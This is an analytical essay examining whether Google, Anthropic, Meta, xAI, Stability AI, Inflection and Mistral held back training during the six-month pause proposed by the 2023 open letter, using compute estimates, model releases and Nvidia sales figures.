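The two models were therefore about equal on text, and the choice of prompts could determine which scored higher. The evidence for Ultra was stronger on images. It scored 59.4 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, against 56.8 per cent for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Google had also trained Ultra on audio and video from the start, so it was the more powerful system in the range of inputs it could handle.

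But nobody could have known these scores in the spring of 2023, so a pause on training has to apply to what a developer sets out to build, and Google set out to beat GPT-4. According to The Information's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*, making the main model at least as good as GPT-4 was a key challenge for the team, and in November it was still unclear whether they had succeeded.

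### When the largest run took place

Ultra's training could have missed the six months only by finishing before 22 March or starting after 22 September.

An early finish doesn't fit what people at Google said. In May, Pichai described Gemini as being at an early stage. In June, Hassabis told Wired that development would take "a number of months" more. Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023) reported that in mid-September Google let a few companies try a relatively large version while it was still developing the largest. The Hindu reported that the largest version would be "more on par with GPT-4".

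A late start is hard to reconcile with Google publishing Ultra's results on 6 December. A run of 68 to 92 days that began on 22 September would have ended between 29 November and 23 December, leaving at most a week to fine-tune the model and test it on dozens of benchmarks. Hassabis also told CNBC on 3 November that Gemini was "looking very good" and was "still in sort of training or fine-tuning". A start after 22 September is feasible only if Ultra was not much bigger than GPT-4, and even then the schedule would have been very tight.

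Ultra's main run therefore almost certainly overlapped with the six months, and any overlap would go against the letter, which covered runs in progress. This is an inference, because Google has confirmed only that it was training some Gemini model on 10 May.

The exact dates of the training run are guesswork. Thompson estimates that it began in May 2023 and ended in November. At the end of May, Patel told AIwire (2023) that Google was probably training Gemini on TPUv4s and that the training could take less than a year. In August, he and Nishball wrote that Google had already begun training Gemini's successor. If they were right, Ultra's main run was probably finished or nearly finished by then, and what Hassabis called "training or fine-tuning" in November was mostly fine-tuning. A run that began in late spring or early summer and ended by early autumn would fit most of these statements.

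### Why Ultra came out late

Gemini did fall behind schedule. In July Hassabis told employees it would be available later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported. Google told some cloud customers to expect it by November, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Google delays cloud rollout of its GPT-4 competitor Gemini*, the large model was the main obstacle.

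Pichai also cancelled launch events planned for early December in California, New York and Washington. The Information reported that he did so after the company found that Gemini could not reliably handle some non-English questions. Google released Pro and Nano on 6 December anyway, and Ultra on 8 February 2024.

These were delays to releases, and the known ones came after the six months had ended. Their causes were mostly commercial. Researchers were trying to make sure Ultra could surpass GPT-4, and one person told The Information that Google seemed to want the model in its own consumer products before giving it to outside developers. Pichai said in November that the company wanted to get Gemini out "as soon as possible" and make sure it was competitive.

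Outsiders know less about delays to the training itself. The Information reported in August that Google's lawyers, fearing a dispute with copyright holders, had once made researchers remove training data taken from textbooks. It is not known whether this delayed the training. Merging two rival laboratories in the middle of the project may also have slowed it for a while, despite Pichai's and Hassabis's hopes.

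Safety testing contributed to the wait for Ultra. In December Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was still completing checks, including red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. The signatories had also wanted outside experts to examine powerful systems, but they wanted agreed safety protocols in place before developers resumed training, whereas Google was testing a model it had already trained.

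## What did Anthropic and Meta train and plan?

Neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have had a model of GPT-4's size in March 2023, so both could train bigger models for some time without reaching the letter's threshold. Staying below it therefore reveals little about their intentions. A better test is whether they approached GPT-4 scale more slowly than they had planned. For each company, the press reported a plan in 2023 that can be compared with a model the company finished in 2024.

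### Anthropic's plan for a bigger Claude

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (July 2023). They believed language models would keep becoming more capable as developers used more computing power, and that safety therefore had to be part of the design from the start (Fortune, 2023). Anthropic shared more of the signatories' worries than most of its competitors, so if the letter had changed any large developer's plans, Anthropic would have been a likely candidate.

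In April 2023 TechCrunch described a document that Anthropic was using to raise money. According to TechCrunch, the company planned to train a model called "Claude-Next" with about 10²⁵ FLOP and expected to spend about $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also warned in it that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic did not publish the document, so these figures depend on TechCrunch's account. Companies usually prepare such documents well before reporters see them, so this one may describe Anthropic's plans from before the letter.

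A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have used slightly less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so Claude-Next as described would have stayed within the letter's terms, though not by a large margin. Epoch AI's dataset *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the bottom of that interval, Claude-Next would have used more compute than GPT-4.

The budget also looks too big for a single run of that size. The French company Mistral AI reportedly spent less than 20 million euros training Mistral Large, released in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates from that sum and the rental price of H100s that the run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips were older and less efficient in early 2023, but even GPT-4, with twice the compute planned for Claude-Next, had reportedly cost only $100 million. Some of Anthropic's billion would have gone on salaries, experiments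 and serving customers, but the rest could have paid for a much larger run than the document described. A forecast published by the venture capital firm a16z put the most expensive models of 2023 at about $100 million, with several developers expected to train billion-dollar models the following year.

Anthropic continued to raise money. In May it raised $450 million in a round led by Spark Capital, with Google and Salesforce's investment arm among the other investors. It said it would spend the money on products, support for business customers and safety research, and mentioned neither a larger model nor a pause. In late September, within days of the end of the six months, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Gizmodo (2023) put this first in a list of AI developments since the letter. The companies must have negotiated at least part of the deal during the six months. Amazon's maximum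 was four times what Anthropic had reportedly planned to spend in 18 months, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic was scaling back. But its models are better evidence of what it did than an investor's commitment.

### From Claude 2 to Claude 3

On 11 July, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announced a successor to Claude 1.3 and promised further improvements over the coming months. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the new model's training data included material from early 2023. Anthropic was therefore still collecting data shortly before the letter, and at least the later stages of training probably took place after it.

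Anthropic did not publish Claude 2's training compute. In August, an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to Amodei that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had each cost something like $100 million. Amodei replied that the "general order of magnitude in very broad terms is not wrong". That could mean anything from about $30 million to $300 million, so we can't tell from it which model used more compute. Epoch AI leaves Claude 2 off its list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which suggests that it used less than half as much compute as GPT-4. This is only moderate evidence, because Epoch AI reviewed seven developers exhaustively and others, including Anthropic, more briefly.

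Claude 2's scores came closer to GPT-4's. On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 71.2 per cent, up from 56.0 for Claude 1.3 and above the 67.0 that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0 per cent, against GPT-4's 92.0. The companies may not have tested their models in the same way, and two benchmarks cannot establish which model was more powerful overall, but the results show how hard it would have been to enforce a threshold based on ability. If better coding had been enough to make a system "more powerful than GPT-4", Claude 2 might have broken the pause with a much smaller training run than GPT-4's.

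Anthropic's next release, Claude 2.1, was an update and "not a new base model", according to the company's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. A base model is what pretraining produces, before a developer refines it, so Anthropic had improved Claude 2 without repeating the most expensive stage of training. One of the main changes raised the input limit from 100,000 tokens to 200,000, a length Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 to handle.

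Anthropic released its next new base models, the Claude 3 family, on 4 March 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest, Opus, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three-quarters of GPT-4's compute. It inferred this from benchmark scores, an unreliable method it also used in part for Gemini Ultra. In one trial, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but the true figure, which Meta disclosed, was 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the estimate for Opus is too low by the same proportion, Opus took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly more than GPT-4.

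*Compute-intensive models* reports that the public web data in Claude 3's training set extends to August 2023. Developers usually assemble most of their data before the main run, so Opus's run probably began in late August at the earliest. It could have overlapped with the last few weeks of the six months the letter asked for, but it could also have started afterwards. About 4,600 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, could have started on 22 September and completed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of December, leaving two months for refinement and testing.

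Anthropic therefore probably complied with the letter if the threshold is measured in compute, unless Opus was larger than GPT-4 and Anthropic started training it in September. There is also no evidence that Anthropic slowed down. Within 11 months of TechCrunch's report, it had released Opus, which Epoch AI estimates was about 1.6 times the size planned for Claude-Next. The 18-month period in the fundraising document would have ended in about October 2024. Nobody outside the company knows whether Opus was Claude-Next under a new name, or when Anthropic had planned to start training it, so a delay of a month or two could have gone unnoticed.

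Amodei's comments also make it unlikely that the letter held Anthropic back. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company would support decisions "not to scale as fast as we could", whether a single company, a group of companies or a government made them. But he was talking about a time when training runs might cost $10 billion and models might pose a serious danger, which he thought could be two or three years away. He wanted Anthropic to have frontier models in the meantime because he thought safety research depended on them. For example, one method has two models debate a question while a human judges, which works only if the models can argue coherently. On Logan Bartlett's podcast on 6 October, while explaining Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, he said he had some sympathy for people who wanted a pause but that their position didn't make much sense to him.

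### Llama 2 and Meta's next model

Meta was even further below the threshold. It released its language model Llama in February 2023. It began training the next version, Llama 2, before the letter appeared on 22 March and continued afterwards. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, date that training to between January and July 2023 but do not say which months went to pretraining and which to refinement. Meta released the model in July.

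Unlike Anthropic, Meta published everything needed to work out the compute. The largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 4 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4. The hardware figures are consistent with this amount of compute. Touvron and colleagues report 1,720,320 chip-hours for this version on the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An A100 has a rated peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run would have needed to average about 43 per cent of that peak, which is well within the usual range. Meta also trained versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on the same amount of text. All four together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7 per cent of the GPT-4 estimate.

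Llama 2 was also clearly weaker than GPT-4. It scored 68.9 per cent on the MMLU exam, against GPT-4's 86.4, and 29.9 per cent on HumanEval, against 67.0. Meta could continue with Llama 2 without breaking the letter's terms, whichever way one reads "powerful".

Meta did delay releasing one model that July, the 34-billion-parameter version, because its staff had not had enough time to red-team it. The delay was a safety precaution, but Meta had already trained the model, and it released the more capable 70-billion-parameter version on schedule.

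On 10 September, 12 days before the end of the six-month pause the letter had called for, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was planning a new AI system. According to Reuters' summary, *Meta is developing a new, more powerful AI system* (2023), Meta wanted the system to be as powerful as OpenAI's most advanced model, several times more powerful than Llama 2, and ready in 2024. The Gulf Times added that training could start in early 2024.

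If "several times more powerful" referred to compute, the plan was too modest for its goal, since even ten times Llama 2's compute would have been only 40 per cent of GPT-4's. In the end, Meta released two smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024 and one with 405 billion parameters in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the pretraining compute of the largest as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times Llama 2's and 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4. Compute had increased by only about 50 per cent from the first Llama to Llama 2.

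Meta kept to its schedule. Its training data for Llama 3 extends to the end of 2023, which fits a main training run starting early in 2024. According to *Compute-intensive models*, Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken about 68 days, leaving ample time before July. Meta's researchers had also chosen a standard dense design over a sparse one because they thought it would train more reliably. OpenAI's Arrakis, which was partly sparse, had failed when the company scaled it up.

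The new model matched GPT-4, as Meta had intended. It scored 87.3 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, against 85.1 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and 73.8 per cent on the MATH benchmark, against 64.5. By then, however, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 89.1 and 89.9 per cent.

| Model | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute |
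|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Released July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Claude 2 | Released July 2023 | Not disclosed | |
| Claude-Next | Reported plan, April 2023 | About 10²⁵ | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Released March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 76% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | Released July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 181% |

Gizmodo wrote in October 2023 that Meta "clearly had no interest in abiding by the six-month AI pause". That is probably right about Meta's attitude, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had publicly opposed the letter. But Meta did comply, without having to give anything up, because no model it is known to have trained in those months came near GPT-4 scale. Meta later produced the model that was reported in September 2023 in the year it had promised, using more compute than the reports had suggested, so there is no delay to attribute to the letter.

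### Why open weights complicate a pause

Meta released the weights of its models, the trained values of all their parameters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their largest models on machines they controlled, and customers sent requests to those machines. This difference matters for any pause because anyone with suitable hardware who downloads a model's weights can run it and train it further. Meta's licence imposes conditions, including a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users seek separate permission, but Meta cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

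A developer that agrees to a pause can stop its own next training run, but if it has already published a model's weights, others can still train that model further. This can happen quickly. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and *LlamaFactory* (2024), which describes software for adapting language models, lists a Chinese version by another group from the same month.

Further training of another developer's model also takes relatively little compute. AI Singapore, a research programme, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on another 200 billion tokens to improve its command of South-East Asian languages. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that this took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 1 per cent of the compute Meta had used to train the original. Nvidia refined the same Llama model with the equivalent of 96 hours on a single H100, less than 1/70,000 of the original compute.

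Anyone setting a compute threshold has to decide how to count such work. If only the new computation counts, both projects fall far below the threshold, even if the resulting model is very capable. If the original training also counts, every adaptation of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 is above GPT-4 scale, even one that a student could do in an afternoon. Epoch AI does not list adaptations of that model separately. The letter's signatories did not address the question.

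In 2023, open weights did little to help developers reach GPT-4 scale. A developer who started from Llama 2 would still have had to supply about 96 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Touvron and colleagues argued that publishing the weights would spare other companies the cost and carbon emissions of pretraining their own models, and publication may have prevented some duplicate runs. Open weights became a much greater problem for a pause in July 2024, when Meta published a model above GPT-4 scale. From then on, a halt to new pretraining at that scale could not have stopped people from improving Meta's model.

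## Did companies whose leaders signed, or which had just started, hold back?

Elon Musk had already registered a competitor to OpenAI when he signed the letter, and Emad Mostaque, another signatory, headed Stability AI. Both men had publicly asked the industry to pause, so if any companies held back because of the letter, theirs should have. Other young companies, such as Inflection AI and Mistral AI, had not asked for a pause and could grow many times over before reaching GPT-4 scale.

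### Musk registered his company first

Musk had helped launch OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. By February 2023 he was approaching researchers about a new laboratory to rival OpenAI, according to Gulf News, citing The Information. On 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, he registered a company, X.AI, in Nevada. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the state filing listed him as sole director.

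xAI already existed when Musk signed the letter, but people often get this order wrong. The Pixel Envy blog post *Grok This* supposed that he had signed and then changed his mind, and *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of a 2026 trial, puts his signature shortly before the company's incorporation. Either version would mean he gave up on the pause after signing.

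Musk did not announce that he had formed X.AI. The filing surfaced on 14 April, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023). Two days earlier, Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) had relayed a Business Insider report that Musk had bought 10,000 graphics processors for one of Twitter's data centres. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, a source told Business Insider that the purchase showed he was "committed" to an AI project at Twitter. Within days, he told Fox News he planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT.

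Musk publicly introduced the company as xAI on 12 July (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Two days later he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

Most of the technical work also fell within the six months. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), published on 3 November, xAI said it had tested its new model, Grok-1, on a Hungarian school mathematics exam that came out at the end of May, "after we collected our dataset". xAI had therefore gathered training data before its public launch in July. After the launch it trained a prototype, Grok-0, and it finished pretraining Grok-1 in October.

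### How big was Grok-1?

xAI did not publish Grok-1's training compute, but it published enough to rule out a breach of the letter's terms. In March 2024 the company released the model's weights, and xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* gives it 314 billion parameters, of which 25 per cent are active for any one token. Because the model is sparse, only those active parameters, about 78.5 billion, count towards training compute. To reach GPT-4 scale, xAI would have needed

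2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 7.85 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹³ tokens

Grok-1 would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to match GPT-4's compute. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion in 2024, with far more time and many more staff. Even if xAI had matched Meta's 15.6 trillion, Grok-1 would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of GPT-4's compute.

The true figure is probably lower. xAI wrote that Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters, used half the training resources of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Half of Llama 2's compute is 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 2.1 trillion tokens if Grok-0 was a dense model. If xAI trained Grok-1 on the same amount of text, it would have needed about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4. The whole range, from 5 to 35 per cent, is well below the threshold.

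The chips are a less helpful guide. Nobody has established whether xAI trained Grok on the 10,000 processors Musk bought for Twitter, or which model of chip they were. Reaching GPT-4 scale would have taken more than six months on that many A100s, or two months on H100s. In its November announcement, xAI boasted of synchronising "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end", which would mean a run at or above GPT-4 scale. But a few lines later it described runs on tens of thousands of chips as what its next model would require, which fits the size of Grok-1 much better.

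xAI itself acknowledged that GPT-4 had used significantly more data and compute. Epoch AI, which reviewed xAI's releases exhaustively, does not list Grok-1 among models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-1 was also weaker. It scored 73.0 per cent on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4, and 23.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark against 42.5. On the Hungarian exam, which xAI's staff marked by hand, it got 59 per cent and GPT-4 got 68.

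Pixel Envy argued that Grok did not violate the letter because it came out seven months later and was less powerful than GPT-4. Only the second reason shows that Musk complied. The letter asked for a six-month pause on training, and xAI was training during the summer, before the six months had ended.

### Why did he sign?

Musk told a technology conference in France on 16 June 2023, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and added that he had wanted to put his view on the record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, also reports that he warned of a possible catastrophe and called for strong regulation.

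After Musk sued OpenAI, the company gave a less flattering explanation in its counterclaims. OpenAI (2025) alleged that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, "most notably Musk", caught up, and that he used the months between the incorporation and the launch to recruit researchers for a rival. The incorporation date is public record, but the motive is OpenAI's inference as a party to the lawsuit. The moratorium would also have stalled little, because by Altman's account OpenAI was not about to train GPT-5.

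The case went to trial in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed his own AI company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt implied, through hours of questioning, that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was ahead. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, 2026), but she would not let the trial turn into one about AI safety. In May the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), which left his reasons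 for signing in 2023 unsettled.

Musk could have been motivated by both fear and rivalry. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, expects nobody to stop and trusts himself more than his competitors has a reason both to sign the letter and to start a company. According to OpenAI, in 2017 and 2018 Musk demanded control of its planned for-profit arm and then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which suggests that he cared a great deal about who was in charge. But his sincerity matters less than it might seem, because signing didn't require him to give anything up. His new company had no model and could not have trained one larger than GPT-4 by September, even if he had wanted it to.

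### Stability AI

Mostaque gave up just as little. In April 2023, less than a month after the letter became news, Stability AI released StableLM language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and promised larger ones. The company described a training dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens. Even training the 7-billion-parameter model on all of it would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

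Stability AI's better-known image generators were no closer to the letter's threshold, which was GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the reported training compute of Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, below 10²³ FLOP, less than half of one per cent of GPT-4's. The signatories had asked nothing of a developer that small, so Mostaque did not break his word by releasing models that spring, but he also had not shown that he would stop if a pause hurt his business.

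### Inflection AI and Mistral

Inflection AI was a year old when the letter appeared. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started it in early 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. It released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. It was not yet a leading AI developer, but by that summer it was planning to become one.

On 29 June, just over three months after the letter's date, Inflection AI (2023) announced $1.3 billion in new funding from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, and said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Fortune (2023) took the announcement as a sign that Inflection meant to surpass GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Inflection AI gave the cluster's combined speed as 22 exaFLOPS (2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second) in the number format commonly used for training. The hardware was adequate for Inflection's reported aim, since at 40 per cent utilisation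 it would match GPT-4's training compute in four weeks.

Part of the hardware was already running. NVIDIA described a cluster of 3,584 H100s that Inflection had developed with the cloud company CoreWeave, and which had just completed an industry speed test. If those chips had been used only for a single training run from the end of June, they could have done about half the computation used to train GPT-4 by 22 September.

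Inflection eventually used 5,000 H100s to train Inflection-2, and announced on 22 November that it had finished the run, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023). Such a run takes 57 days at the usual utilisation, but this one may have taken half that because the company used a less precise number format in which the chips work faster. Most or all of the run probably took place after the six months had ended. It would have been permissible during those months too, because it used slightly less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The company said it was already looking forward to training larger models on the full cluster, and it invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here".

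Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that about six months after the letter, Hoffman accused the people behind it of "virtue signaling" and said this hurt their cause. Aidan Gomez, who ran another start-up, Cohere, had called a pause "not plausibly implementable" in June.

Inflection stopped growing soon afterwards because Suleyman and much of his team left for Microsoft in March 2024, a move unrelated to the letter. Epoch AI lists no Inflection model above about 10²⁵ FLOP.

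Mistral started later still. Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in the spring of 2023, at about the time the pause would have begun. It released its first model on 27 September, five days after the pause would have ended. The model had only about 7 billion parameters and was far below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the company first matched GPT-4 in July 2024, with Mistral Large 2.

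### Was six months long enough to catch up?

A request to an industry's leading companies does not reach companies founded later. In March 2023 xAI had not yet announced itself and Mistral barely existed, so neither could have helped negotiate a pause. Even if both had agreed to one, they would have lost nothing, because a limit set at the leader's level restrains only the leader and perhaps one or two others. Companies below that level may keep training until they reach it.

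In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered a question about other countries by saying that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'" and that nobody would win by being first to develop an uncontrollable system. The first claim can be checked against what the newer companies did.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 1–7 × 10²⁴ | 5–35% |
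| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 48% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 52% |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101% |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 141% |

The range for Grok-1 comes from the calculation above, and the other figures come from Epoch AI. The institute was right about compute, because none of the three companies had reached GPT-4 scale by 22 September 2023. Mistral and xAI reached it ten and eleven months later, respectively.

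Matching GPT-4's performance took less time. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, counted four models in GPT-4's class on 8 March 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. A month earlier he would have counted none. By his count, OpenAI's lead had lasted almost exactly a year from GPT-4's release, about twice as long as the six-month pause the letter proposed.

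Inflection-2.5 also shows why a limit on compute would have slowed the followers only a little. According to the company, it approached GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Willison was surprised that anyone outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's compute, and Inflection may have relied on an estimate. Epoch AI doubts the exact figure, because 40 per cent of its own estimate for GPT-4 is less than the 10²⁵ FLOP Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. But even with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could nearly match GPT-4 and stay well within a limit set at GPT-4's compute.

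These dates come close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI probably did not start its main run for a larger model until the spring of 2024. OpenAI went a year without increasing its pretraining scale, for its own reasons, and several competitors caught up. They also had newer chips and better methods than OpenAI had used in 2022, so the delay was not the only cause. The institute's reassurance holds only for a pause that ended after six months. The open-ended pause in its April brief could have lasted a year, and OpenAI would then have lost most of its lead.

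The milder idea that the signatories borrowed from OpenAI, a limit on how fast training compute grows, would have had the opposite bias if regulators had applied it company by company. It would have fallen hardest on newcomers, which have to increase their compute much faster than the leader to catch up. xAI would have hit the limit almost at once. In February 2025, less than two years after Musk registered the company, it released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's compute, and identifies it as the first in its data to exceed 10²⁶. A pact among the leading developers of March 2023 would therefore have left out the company that trained the largest known model two years later, although Musk conceded at the 2026 trial that xAI had a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*.

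## Did chip purchases or the growth of training compute slow?

A purchase of tens of thousands of chips is harder to hide than a training run, because Nvidia has to report its revenue every quarter. The letter allowed such purchases, so they don't show whether developers complied with it, but they help show whether developers slowed down.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's data-centre business sells AI chips and the equipment that links them into clusters. Its revenue was $4.28 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023 (NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*) and $10.32 billion in the next quarter. By January 2024, quarterly revenue had reached $18.4 billion, five times the figure a year earlier (NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*). The table also shows the total revenue Nvidia had forecast for each quarter and how much it had committed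 to spend with its suppliers.

| Quarter ending ($ billion) | Data-centre revenue | Change on previous quarter | Total revenue forecast | Actual total revenue | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2023 | 3.6 | | | 6.1 | |
| 30 April 2023 | 4.3 | +18% | | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 30 July 2023 | 10.3 | +141% | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| 29 October 2023 | 14.5 | +41% | 16.0 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| 28 January 2024 | 18.4 | +27% | 20.0 | 22.1 | 16.1 |

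The largest increase came in the quarter ending 30 July, which fell entirely within the six months. Cloud providers and large consumer internet companies were the leading buyers, and NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* attributes the demand primarily to the development of large language models and generative AI.

Some of the money came from buyers the signatories probably didn't have in mind. China and other places affected by new American export rules had consistently supplied 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. Subtracting 25 per cent from the July quarter's revenue still leaves $7.7 billion, about 80 per cent more than the April quarter's full total. Customers also used many of the chips to run finished models or to recommend posts and videos, and Nvidia's revenue figures don't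 separate those uses from training.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Nvidia was moving customers from the A100 to the more expensive H100, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 64.6 to 76.0 per cent between the April and January quarters, so part of the revenue growth came from higher margins. But an H100 is also about three times as fast as an A100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, slightly faster than Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Growth has been slower since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

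### Orders from before the letter

A chip that arrived in June 2023 may have been ordered before the pause letter was published in March. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it and mounts each processor next to its memory, a step called advanced packaging. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting the supply of AI chips and would take about 18 months to clear. Analysts at the bank UBS later estimated that the wait for an H100 in 2023 was 8 to 11 months. Even after delivery, an inexperienced buyer could need months to get the systems working, Nvidia told investors in May 2023, according to excerpts from the call published by CapEdge.

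Sales up to July therefore partly reflect decisions from before the letter, including the rush that followed ChatGPT. Nvidia's forecast of 24 May is less affected by this problem, because customers who wanted to postpone orders in response to the letter had already had two months to say so. NVIDIA (2023) predicted total revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July, 53 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and sales went on to beat the forecast by $2.5 billion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand". MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes the forecast to demand that Nvidia could see several quarters ahead.

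Nvidia's supply commitments are even stronger evidence because they put its own money at risk. They rose from $7.3 billion at the end of April 2023 to $17.1 billion at the end of October. In its July-quarter commentary, Nvidia attributed the increase up to then largely to the long-term needs of its data-centre business. The company knew how costly excess stock could be, having recorded $1.34 billion in inventory provisions and related charges in the July quarter of 2022. It would probably not have more than doubled its commitments if its largest customers had been hinting at a pause. The commitments slipped to $16.1 billion in January, but Nvidia cited shorter lead times for some components and forecast another rise in revenue.

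Total sales can't show whether an individual company held back, though. That would require knowing what each company bought. In a shortage, sales depend on Nvidia's supply as well as on demand. If one developer had cut its order because of the letter, Nvidia could have sold those chips to the next customer in the queue, and its revenue would have been the same.

### Who bought the chips?

Nvidia does not publish how many chips each customer buys. The most widely quoted estimates come from the market research firm Omdia. Club386's *Nvidia sold 500,000 AI GPUs, Meta and Microsoft purchased most* presents them as covering the third quarter of 2023, with Meta and Microsoft each buying more than 150,000 chips and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each buying about 50,000. If 150,000 chips were all H100s and could be linked together, they would match GPT-4's training compute in about four days.

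These numbers are only a rough guide. The six companies' shares add up to the entire half million, leaving no chips for other buyers such as CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied Inflection. It is also unclear which chips Omdia counted. Club386 reports a mixture of A100s and H100s, but Palazzolo's *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* describes an Omdia chart of H100s and H800s, a version for the Chinese market. Palazzolo showed the chart to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it "directionally accurate".

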